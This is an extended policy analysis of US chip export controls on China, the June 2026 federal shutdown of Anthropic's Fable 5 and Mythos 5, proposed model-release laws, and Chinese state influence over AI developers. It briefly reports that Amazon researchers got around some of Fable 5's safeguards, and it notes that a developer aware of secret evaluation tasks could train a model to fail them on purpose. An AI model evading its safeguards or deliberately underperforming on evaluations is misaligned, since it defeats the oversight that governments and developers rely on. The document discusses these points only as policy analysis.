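In August 2022, BIS sent Nvidia and AMD notices limiting some of their exports, and on 7 October it issued the first broad controls (Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*, 2022). Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that it could still sell to China. A year later, BIS updated the controls with three more rules (summarised in the National Law Review), and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20.

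In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes the rule as an attempt to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted certain safety and security conditions. The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May, two days before exporters had to comply with most of it. The firm says the administration also warned companies that day that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American export controls.

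Policy on the H20 changed even faster. The government banned exports in April 2025, said in July that it would allow them again, and in August got Nvidia to agree to give it 15 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) went further and ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences for the much more powerful H200. The bureau would instead consider each application on its merits.

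The conditions, set out in the Federal Register, protect American buyers. Sales to China must not take factory capacity from them, and shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the supplier has shipped for use in the United States. That limit would stop rising once American buyers moved on to newer chips. The Chinese buyer must also screen its remote users.

At the same time, the government raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026). Chips bound for China pass through the United States first, so the tariff probably works much like a tax on those sales. This gives the government, like Nvidia, some financial interest in sales of a product that the government restricts on security grounds.

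Nvidia loses revenue whenever the government blocks a sale, yet the government depends on Nvidia and its resellers to identify buyers. American export law treats a seller who is aware that a violation is highly probable as knowing about it, so sellers cannot legally ignore warning signs, but they have little commercial reason to investigate their buyers closely. In May 2026, BIS had to remind exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that exports to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licences, as they have since November 2023. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had obtained chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia.

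The disagreement became public in July 2026, when a White House official said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build its Kimi K3 model and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed (Stan 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). On 9 November, Huang resigned during an internal investigation into a personal relationship (Revell, Kazin and Betz 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid investigation*). The relationship was with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips (Stan 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

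Nvidia then created a board-level export control committee, and its trade compliance team now reports to it (Bonifacic, 2026, *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation*). The Star's *Jensen Huang’s departure may signal tighter US controls on AI chip exports* (2026) suggested that policy might tighten, and it did a week after Huang's resignation. But BIS had been working on the remote-access rule for some time, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. The resignation may have affected the rule's timing more than its content.

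American AI developers have the opposite interest from Nvidia. They compete with Chinese developers, and with Chinese buyers for chips, so tighter controls help them in both respects. The controls give Washington no leverage over American developers, which matters for any agreement that would have to limit both sides.

### How much have the controls held China back?

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's total, and its flagship chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Somala and Bye conclude that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026, and that Huawei will probably stay about four years behind until 2030. The comparison leaves out other Chinese and American chip designers.

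In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated how many chips a single site in Inner Mongolia holds. From satellite images, they identified the cooling equipment on each building, calculated how much heat it could remove, and used this to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. They then assumed that each building was filled with the chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. This gave about 113,000 working chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

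The Chinese data centre at Horinger has an estimated capacity of about 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90 per cent range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, and even the top of that range is about 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Comparing the largest sites is a weaker guide to the two countries' total capacity, though, because a country can spread its chips over many buildings or rent chips abroad.

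Renting foreign computing power has been very important for China, which may have been renting about as much as Huawei, its leading chip company, makes in a year. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade site's summary of a South China Morning Post report, puts China's remote access to foreign computing power in 2026 at the equivalent of 1 million H100s, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 0.75 to 1.1 million H100s if its chips average between half and three-quarters of an H100.

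The November rule immediately affected at least one deal. Moonshot abandoned a $150 million plan to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the end-October price of $7.72 an hour for a B300, a Blackwell chip, that money would have rented about 2,200 of them for a year, equivalent to about 5,500 H100s. That is roughly seven times the new limit. The contract's actual price and length may have differed.

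Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.AI (Zhipu), has already delayed its next flagship model. One source blamed this partly on American developers' safeguards against distillation (training a model on the answers of a more capable one). Moonshot's estimate is a forecast, and companies may exaggerate the harm to try to get the rule changed.

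The lag in models looks much smaller than the lag in chips. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) estimates that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. A percentage like this can understate the difference in error rates. If one model scores 97 out of 100 on a test and another scores 94, the gap is about 3 per cent, but the weaker model makes twice as many mistakes.

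Chinese developers seem to have kept up partly by using rented chips, distillation and more efficient designs. Z.AI says its new GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, matches models about three times as large. Washington and the American developers have now moved against chip rental and distillation at the same time, so Chinese developers' past success under export controls is a poor guide to the next few years.

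TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei hardware. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek cannot buy enough computing power elsewhere, and Huawei needs a leading developer to show that its chips work and improve their software. However, running a finished model is easier than training a new one, and better software would not by itself give Huawei more chips.

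### Can Washington do this alone?

Four American partners hold essential parts of the supply chain.

| Partner | What its companies supply | What its government has done |
|---|---|---|
| **Netherlands** | ASML's lithography machines | Kept the most advanced machines out of China, and restricted some older ones from 2023 |
| **Japan** | Chipmaking equipment and chemicals | Restricted 23 types of equipment in 2023 |
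| **Taiwan** | TSMC's manufacturing | Put Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list in 2025 |
| **South Korea** | Fast memory | Sought American exemptions for Samsung and SK Hynix factories in China |

The number of partners Washington needs depends on the product. ASML has no competitor in the most advanced lithography machines, so the Dutch government alone can stop their sale to China. American and Japanese companies compete in many other kinds of equipment. If only the United States restricted sales of that equipment, China could buy it from Japanese companies instead.

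The United States can threaten hesitant partners with the foreign direct product rule, but this causes resentment. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay from mid-2025, argues that the 2022 controls dragged Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute. Both countries still resisted American demands to police how customers used the equipment and what their own citizens could do for Chinese companies. The rule also gives foreign manufacturers a reason to avoid American parts. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) notes that American controls on commercial satellites may have helped rival space industries grow.

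The November rule also puts pressure on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes to China. Exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to these countries. Customers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports on the shipments, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can get chips more easily than a Malaysian one. Stan reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

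Countries that host the data centres bear some of the cost. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly price of renting a B300 chip had fallen 7 per cent since the end of October. If host countries come to see American supplies as unreliable, they may turn to China once it has chips to spare. In 2024, Winter-Levy noted that Saudi Arabia, which faced limits on buying American chips, had recently invested $400 million in the Chinese AI company Zhipu.

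### Could chips buy an agreement?

Winter-Levy distinguishes a strategy of control, which keeps advanced AI within a small group of allies, from a strategy of leverage, which uses exports to win concessions. The two conflict in China's case, because Washington can bargain with a restriction only if it is willing to lift it, and many supporters of chip controls want to preserve the American lead. Anthropic, which hopes to "lock in" that lead, would presumably not want to give it up in exchange for a promise.

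Controls might still help cooperation by giving China a reason to bargain and by producing equipment that could later monitor an agreement. They might also make a slowdown possible without China. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* how the gap between American and Chinese models would change if American developers slowed down together. China draws on American technology through smuggled chips and distillation, but also has its own talent and domestic chips. The more it relies on American technology, the less it could catch up during an American slowdown, provided that the United States could cut off its access.

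The Cairo Review essay takes the opposite view, arguing that controls aimed at China have blocked progress on an international safety regime, because no such regime can work without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. It adds that the controls encourage China to build its own supply chain. It also raises the same concern as Ferguson, that China might act against Taiwan if it thought the United States was pulling ahead.

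Events support parts of both arguments. After Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule that extended export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. In exchange, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, China suspended new controls on rare earths and agreed to license exports of several other minerals. So the two governments can trade concessions on export controls. But China had announced its rare-earth controls only ten days after the American rule took effect. Much of the deal returned both sides to their September positions, and none of it limited AI.

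The events of 2026 suggest that export controls do not prevent all cooperation. In July, Yu (2026) warned in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that the accusations against Moonshot were raising tensions, yet Trump and Xi agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel two months later. The remote-access rule took effect the day they met in Shenzhen, and Bessent still described an understanding on military AI afterward.

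However, none of these agreements required either country to slow its AI development, and the published accounts mention no concession on chips in return. The year's events therefore do not show whether China would accept a demanding limit while the controls remained, or whether Washington would relax the controls to get one. The same officials could now offer to relax the controls in exchange for such a limit. Bessent's Treasury Department handles much of the AI diplomacy with China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November rule.

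It is less clear that Beijing would want what Washington could offer. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese regulators questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. Moonshot was still seeking Nvidia chips abroad in November 2026. Chinese developers want the best hardware now, while their government also wants independence from American suppliers. Chip controls therefore probably give Washington more leverage over the companies than over the government, which would sign any agreement. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but the controls have given its developers a much stronger reason to help build it. Washington also cannot promise that American developers will drop their safeguards against distillation, because the companies make that decision themselves.

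Even if the United States and China both wanted a deal on chips, they would have trouble with the terms. A government can reimpose a mineral control in a day, but chips keep working for years after delivery. If the United States released a large shipment in return for a Chinese promise to limit training, China could keep the chips and break the promise. Renting out access to chips would suit such a bargain better, because the data centre's owner can cut off a customer at once. The November rule makes this kind of access illegal above a low limit without a BIS licence, so the most easily reversible concession now depends on how readily BIS grants licences.

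## Can governments decide which models are released, and to whom?

Chip controls limit what foreign developers can build. In June 2026, the US government went further and tried to control who could use finished American models. Within hours, Anthropic's two best models were unavailable worldwide. So the government can stop a release, at least when the model runs on an American company's servers. It is less clear whether the law allows this, or whether other countries can rely on how Washington decides.

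### What happened in June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of frontier models. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, decides this using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with officials. The White House's May draft had allowed 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*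 (2026).

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, but another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

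On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it now needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Americans could still legally use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

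| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| **12 June** | Commerce requires a licence, and Anthropic shuts off both models |
| **26 June** | Commerce lets a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group only |
| **30 June** | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models |
| **1 July** | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Accounts of the restoration differ because they describe different steps. Rasser says that public access returned on 30 June, after 18 days, but this is the day the legal restriction ended. Anthropic's timeline in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows that users got Fable 5 back the next day, 19 days after the letter. Mythos 5 returned more gradually. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over giving it to foreign partners, although it no longer needed a licence to do so.

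OpenAI received no such letter, but it said the government had asked it to start GPT-5.6 with a limited preview. Altman called this "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

### Was the shutdown justified?

The government's account comes from David Sacks, its former AI "czar". He said the Amazon technique made a cyber weapon operable, and that officials acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The letter cited officials' related fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

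Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only routine defensive work. In its tests, weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one of those flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also leads to refusals of a larger number of harmless requests.

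Anthropic's comparison is the most specific evidence that either side has published, although Anthropic had an interest in the result. If the comparison is right, the shutdown kept very little from Chinese or Russian spies, who could have got the same help elsewhere. But officials did not have the comparison on 12 June, and a company that knew the technology well had sent them a worrying report, so it was reasonable to want a pause while somebody checked whether the technique worked more widely.

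A worldwide ban with no end date was a poor way to get the security problem fixed. By Anthropic's account, the letter gave no details of the concern, which would make it hard to address. Some observers suspected the ban was revenge for the company's dispute with the Pentagon. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions another theory, that Anthropic had angered the White House by sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company. There is too little public evidence to rule out either theory.

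### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department's letter was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The department can send such letters without first making a public rule, and has often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes such letters as ordinary but the breadth of this one as unprecedented.

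Under American law, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a French engineer in California makes a "deemed export" to France. But somebody in Paris who uses Fable 5 never sees its code or weights. They send a question to Anthropic's server and get an answer back. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be controlling.

| Possible export | Argument for the government | Main difficulty |
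|---|---|---|
| **The weights** | They are the technology itself | They stay on the server, so a control would affect only foreign staff who handle them |
| **The answers** | Some could help build cyber weapons, which are already subject to export controls | The letter covered whole models, and most answers are harmless |
| **Access to the model** | A rival could use many answers to train a copy (distillation) | The department had long treated remote use of software as a service, not an export |

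Distillation is the government's best argument for controlling access, since Chinese developers do seem to have used it to learn a lot from American models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the department's own rules weigh against it. They exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make object code an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every conversation with a model one. The argument would also support a limit on bulk querying much better than a ban on a Canadian lawyer asking for help with a contract.

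The letter has other legal problems. The department had concluded in three published opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to software is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought it lacked that power, though legislators sometimes pass laws just to remove doubt. One of the two provisions in the letter also concerns military intelligence in particular countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the fear of foreign military intelligence had some basis, but finds no precedent for using it to restrict all foreigners.

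No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its legal powers. Calling the letter unreasonable would not have been enough, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on challenging government agencies. Legion also invoked the "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency can claim vast economic powers only if Congress has clearly granted them. That doctrine was central to the case in which the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February.

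Legion dropped the suit once the department lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, Legion's law firm. The department could therefore still send the same letter to another developer. Its legal case for restricting access would be weak, but the developer might lose weeks of business before a judge ruled against the department.

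### A licence in all but name?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by Adam Conner, head of technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The government now sets the standards for the most powerful models and influences who gets them early and when the public gets them. No single step creates a licence, but Conner thinks that together they amount to one, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic.

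OpenAI's behaviour supports him. It changed its launch plans at the government's request, gave the government the names of its first customers and waited for approval. We can't know whether OpenAI would have done the same without the letter to Anthropic. It may have wanted good relations with officials anyway, and it described the limited release as a "short-term step" towards wider availability.

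"De facto licensing" seems a fair description, but the arrangement differs from real licensing in important ways. A licensing law would normally tell companies who must apply, what they have to show, how long the regulator has to decide and where they can appeal. The executive order specifies none of this. A developer could also refuse to take part without breaking any law, though it would be taking a risk.

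The White House finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. On 4 August, officials previewed it to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that they largely left out developers of open models, so the firms best placed to comply with the rules also saw them first. The public does not know exactly which models are covered, which companies take part or what legal authority the government is relying on.

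*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes how Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued four government offices on 1 September to get the documents. Because it is a freedom of information case, winning would reveal the rules without deciding whether they are lawful. The administration was still refusing to release information in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

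Keeping the tests themselves secret is easy to defend. A foreign intelligence service that knew which hacking tasks the NSA worried about would learn something about American weaknesses. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them. These reasons don't apply to deadlines, the list of participating companies or the right to an explanation.

### Can a developer show its model to an ally?

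According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unknown in October whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters most to bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which depend on developers for access.

The executive order gives the American government access to models before "other trusted partners". If an allied institute counts as one of those partners, it has to wait, and American officials help decide whether it gets access at all. Suppose (with invented timings) that a developer gives the American government access 40 days before public release and trusted partners access 10 days before. A British team that would once have started testing alongside the Americans, as it did with a Claude model in 2024, would have 10 days instead of 40.

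The 12 June letter implied a stricter rule. British testers are foreign persons, so even a closely supervised test of Mythos 5 would have needed an American licence while the controls lasted.

Sharing has not stopped entirely. The British institute still tested GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards. But OpenAI had already released the model when the results came out, so they do not show whether the institute had access before the release or whether OpenAI had to ask permission. An ally that gets access only after release can still warn its own hospitals and power companies, but it is too late to persuade the developer to fix a problem before attackers find it.

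The shutdown also hurt allies that were using the models to defend their networks, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) quotes Omran Sharaf, an official from the United Arab Emirates, who wanted trusted partners to help shape such controls "rather than having something that gets imposed". An EU official said in the same article that the bloc would discuss frontier models with Washington but would not negotiate over its own laws.

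### What would a proper law look like?

The European Union already has a law for the largest models, the AI Act of 2024. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That threshold is no longer high. A data centre with the computing power of a million H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of capacity, would pass it in about seven hours.

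Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft, but it does not need permission to release the model. The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act scheduled these enforcement powers to begin in August 2026.

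Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which wrote the June letter, and let the government block dangerous models.

| Route | Who decides | On what evidence | What appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **June letter** | The commerce secretary | A report from another company, with no public findings | Narrow: mainly whether the department exceeded its powers |
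| **Voluntary framework** | The NSA director decides which models count; the developer formally decides on release | Classified tests of hacking ability | None in the executive order |
| **EU AI Act** | The developer decides on release; the Commission can intervene | The developer's tests, plus any the Commission runs | EU courts |
| **FRONTIER Act** | A new Commerce regulator could block a dangerous model | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Federal courts, by default |
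| **MONITOR Act** | The regulator would have to approve an advanced model before release | Evaluations before release | Federal courts, by default |
| **SAFE AI Act** | The regulator could block models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Evaluations, including by government staff inside companies | Federal courts, by default |

"By default" means that American courts can normally review an agency's decisions unless Congress limits this, as it did for export controls.

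Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would leave developers the most freedom, but without binding standards a company might struggle to predict what would get its model blocked. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make it clearest who decides, but every advanced release would have to wait for an official's decision. The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious and exists only as a discussion draft. Its evaluators could notice a danger while a company was still building the model. However, most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, while developers release new models every few months.

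Rasser, who works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, proposes an independent agency with more graduated powers. It would normally review a model for 30 days before release and publish its findings. In an emergency, it would spend up to 72 hours checking the specific claim before imposing a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days. Only the gravest threats would lead to an emergency order, while a minor way around a model's safeguards would lead to a software fix and monitoring.

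Such an agency could have improved on the June shutdown by ordering a narrower remedy, telling Anthropic to block one technique while leaving the rest of the model running. It would not necessarily have restored Fable 5 sooner, because a temporary order under this plan could last about a month, longer than the shutdown did.

The new agency would also need staff. Rasser would build it on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has about 30 people and spends roughly a tenth as much as its British counterpart. He argues that a statutory agency would carry strictly less risk of industry influence than the current system, in which the shutdown began with a private report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and, in his view, also competes with it. That claim is too strong, because large developers might influence a permanent agency for decades, whereas June's process, though arbitrary,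 lasted under three weeks. Even so, outsiders can spot favouritism more easily when an agency has to publish its reasons.

### Where control over release fails

All of these routes work best when the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, because it can then watch for misuse and cut off customers. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and train the safeguards away. No official can recall the copies, so the government's only chance to decide is before publication.

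American policy is currently strictest on the models that are easiest to control. The June letter covered models that Anthropic could switch off within hours. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the voluntary framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. The framework exempted open models from review when officials presented it in August, although the officials said they were considering adding them, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Export rules also exempt widely published software, so an American developer might escape them by giving its weights away. Few leading developers would give up that much revenue to avoid a licence, but the exemption still gives them an incentive to release models in a form that is harder to control.

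Adding American open-weight models to the framework would not affect Chinese ones. The framework depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government, and a person familiar with the discussions told Axios that "China doesn't care about that." Washington could bar American firms from using Chinese models, but that would do little to deter a criminal gang that had already downloaded one.

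Governments can still gain time by controlling release. If open-weight models catch up with a blocked model after nine months, blocking it protects the public for nine months at most. The delay mostly just postpones the problem unless defenders use it to find and repair the flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit. The June order set up a clearinghouse for this kind of work.

Rules about release also don't cover how developers use and protect their models internally. OpenAI and Anthropic found the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December while testing unreleased models. A developer can use such a model for its own research, or have the weights stolen, without ever asking to release it. Of the three American bills, the SAFE AI Act seems best suited to this problem because it would put evaluators inside the companies.

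### Speed or predictability?

The best argument for broad discretion is speed. A new way to make a model write attack code can spread online within hours. A public rulemaking takes months, while the Commerce Department needed only a letter to act. A law that made officials wait for a full hearing would be useless in the cases that matter most.

A government that has to act fast mostly needs freedom at the start, but much of the disruption in June came later. No rule required the department to explain its action after three days or end it after thirty. When it let some users return to Mythos 5 on 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. A foreign hospital that builds its security around an American model has to plan for such changes, and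 it may choose a somewhat worse model that nobody can switch off.

It is hard to tell how many foreign users will react this way. Lawfare points out that on OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Much of that growth probably reflects low prices, and it began long before the shutdown. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily. Even so, the figure shows that users have alternatives, which limits how often Washington can use its power without weakening it.

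The June shutdown showed that the United States can make a private company withdraw a model everywhere within a day, so it could enforce a promise to a rival to keep some capability off the market. The rival could check such a promise more easily than a limit on training, because it can see what is on sale. But the legal basis for the shutdown might not survive a court case, and the next president could decline to use it. A statute would make the promise more believable.

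China would also notice that the head of a spy agency decides which models the framework covers, and that the US government gets them first. The order calls for limits on how officials use that access, but no outsider can check whether officials follow them. A Chinese official might well see what Americans consider a safety review as a month's head start for American spies. A civilian evaluator with published rules would give that official less reason to think so.

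## How much control does China have over its AI developers?

AI development is not purely market-led in the United States or purely state-led in China, though people often contrast the two countries this way. The US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. China's government has wider powers over its developers, but it owns little of the best-known ones and probably does not choose most of what they research.

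### Who owns and funds the developers?

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. The company's first funding round, in June 2026, raised about 51 billion yuan, including around 20 billion from Liang himself. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that leading the round kept him in control. Most other investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, without voting rights. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), which traces shareholders through Chinese company filings, found one exception, a national AI fund with a 0.28 per cent stake.

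State investors supplied 27 per cent of DeepSeek's second funding round, which raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion), compared with 2 per cent of the first, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as summarised by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. Investors again received no voting rights, according to 郑 (2026) in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) puts the second-round investors' combined stake at 17.3 per cent. If stakes are proportional to contributions, the second-round state investors own about 4.7 per cent of DeepSeek.

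Government bodies also own part of Moonshot indirectly. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, holds 51.8 per cent of its Beijing company, and none of the 13 direct shareholders is a government body. But several are funds with investors of their own, and WireScreen traced 18.1 per cent of the company through them to 18 government bodies, including 7.4 per cent to the national pension fund.

These figures are a better guide to who would profit from Moonshot than to who runs it. If a city owned half of a fund that owned 10 per cent of the company, WireScreen would count 5 per cent as the city's, although the fund's manager would normally vote the fund's shares. Chinese filings also leave out the offshore holding companies through which many foreign investors own their shares. Still, the state's role is growing. Cheng (2026) reported in May that China Mobile and state-backed funds from Beijing and Shanghai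 had become shareholders.

Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is a large company listed in New York and Hong Kong. It can pay for AI from its online shopping and cloud businesses, so it needs state money less than a start-up might. It has also invested in three of the five leading Chinese start-ups, including Moonshot.

### Who holds the five powers at DeepSeek?

| Power | Who holds it |
|---|---|
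| **Ownership** | Liang, who keeps nearly all the votes |
| **Funding** | Liang and mostly private investors; state investors supplied about 19 per cent of the two rounds |
| **Direction of research** | Mostly Liang, within the limits of the chips he can get |
| **Access** | The company, which publishes its weights; the government must approve public services in China |
| **Veto over use** | The government; the company gave up most of its own veto by publishing the weights |

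Liang has repeatedly told investors that he is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Jiang. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and that AGI is not their goal. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) similarly describes official plans as focused on aims such as raising manufacturing productivity. If they are right, Liang's company, China's best-known start-up, is pursuing a goal the government did not set, though the government has not stopped it.

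The Chinese government has much more power to block company decisions than its ownership stakes suggest. In November 2020, regulators halted the record share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulators in a speech the month before. Anthropic took the Pentagon to court and won one of its two cases, but a Chinese developer would be very unlikely to sue its own government.

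### Written rules and actual practice

**Registration.** Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should test their models with at least 2,000 questions, and a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of prompts that it is supposed to refuse.

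Chinese authorities enforce rules on what AI products show people. In spring 2026, the internet regulator penalised three apps for breaking rules on labelling AI content, according to Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), a news digest. HSToday's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion* reported that a US House committee found that DeepSeek's answers follow Communist Party propaganda. But the 2023 rules exempt models that companies do not offer to the public in China. Registration therefore gives Beijing a lot of control over chatbots' answers but much less over the models developers train for their own use, which a limit on training runs would have to cover.

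**Money and computing.** China's Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 prioritises expanding the country's AI infrastructure. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* finds that the heaviest state support goes to chips, not models. Some local governments also give out "compute vouchers" worth 1 to 10 million yuan a year per organisation. These could matter to a small firm, but DeepSeek would reportedly have to pay about 19 million yuan for one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, roughly twice the value of the largest voucher.

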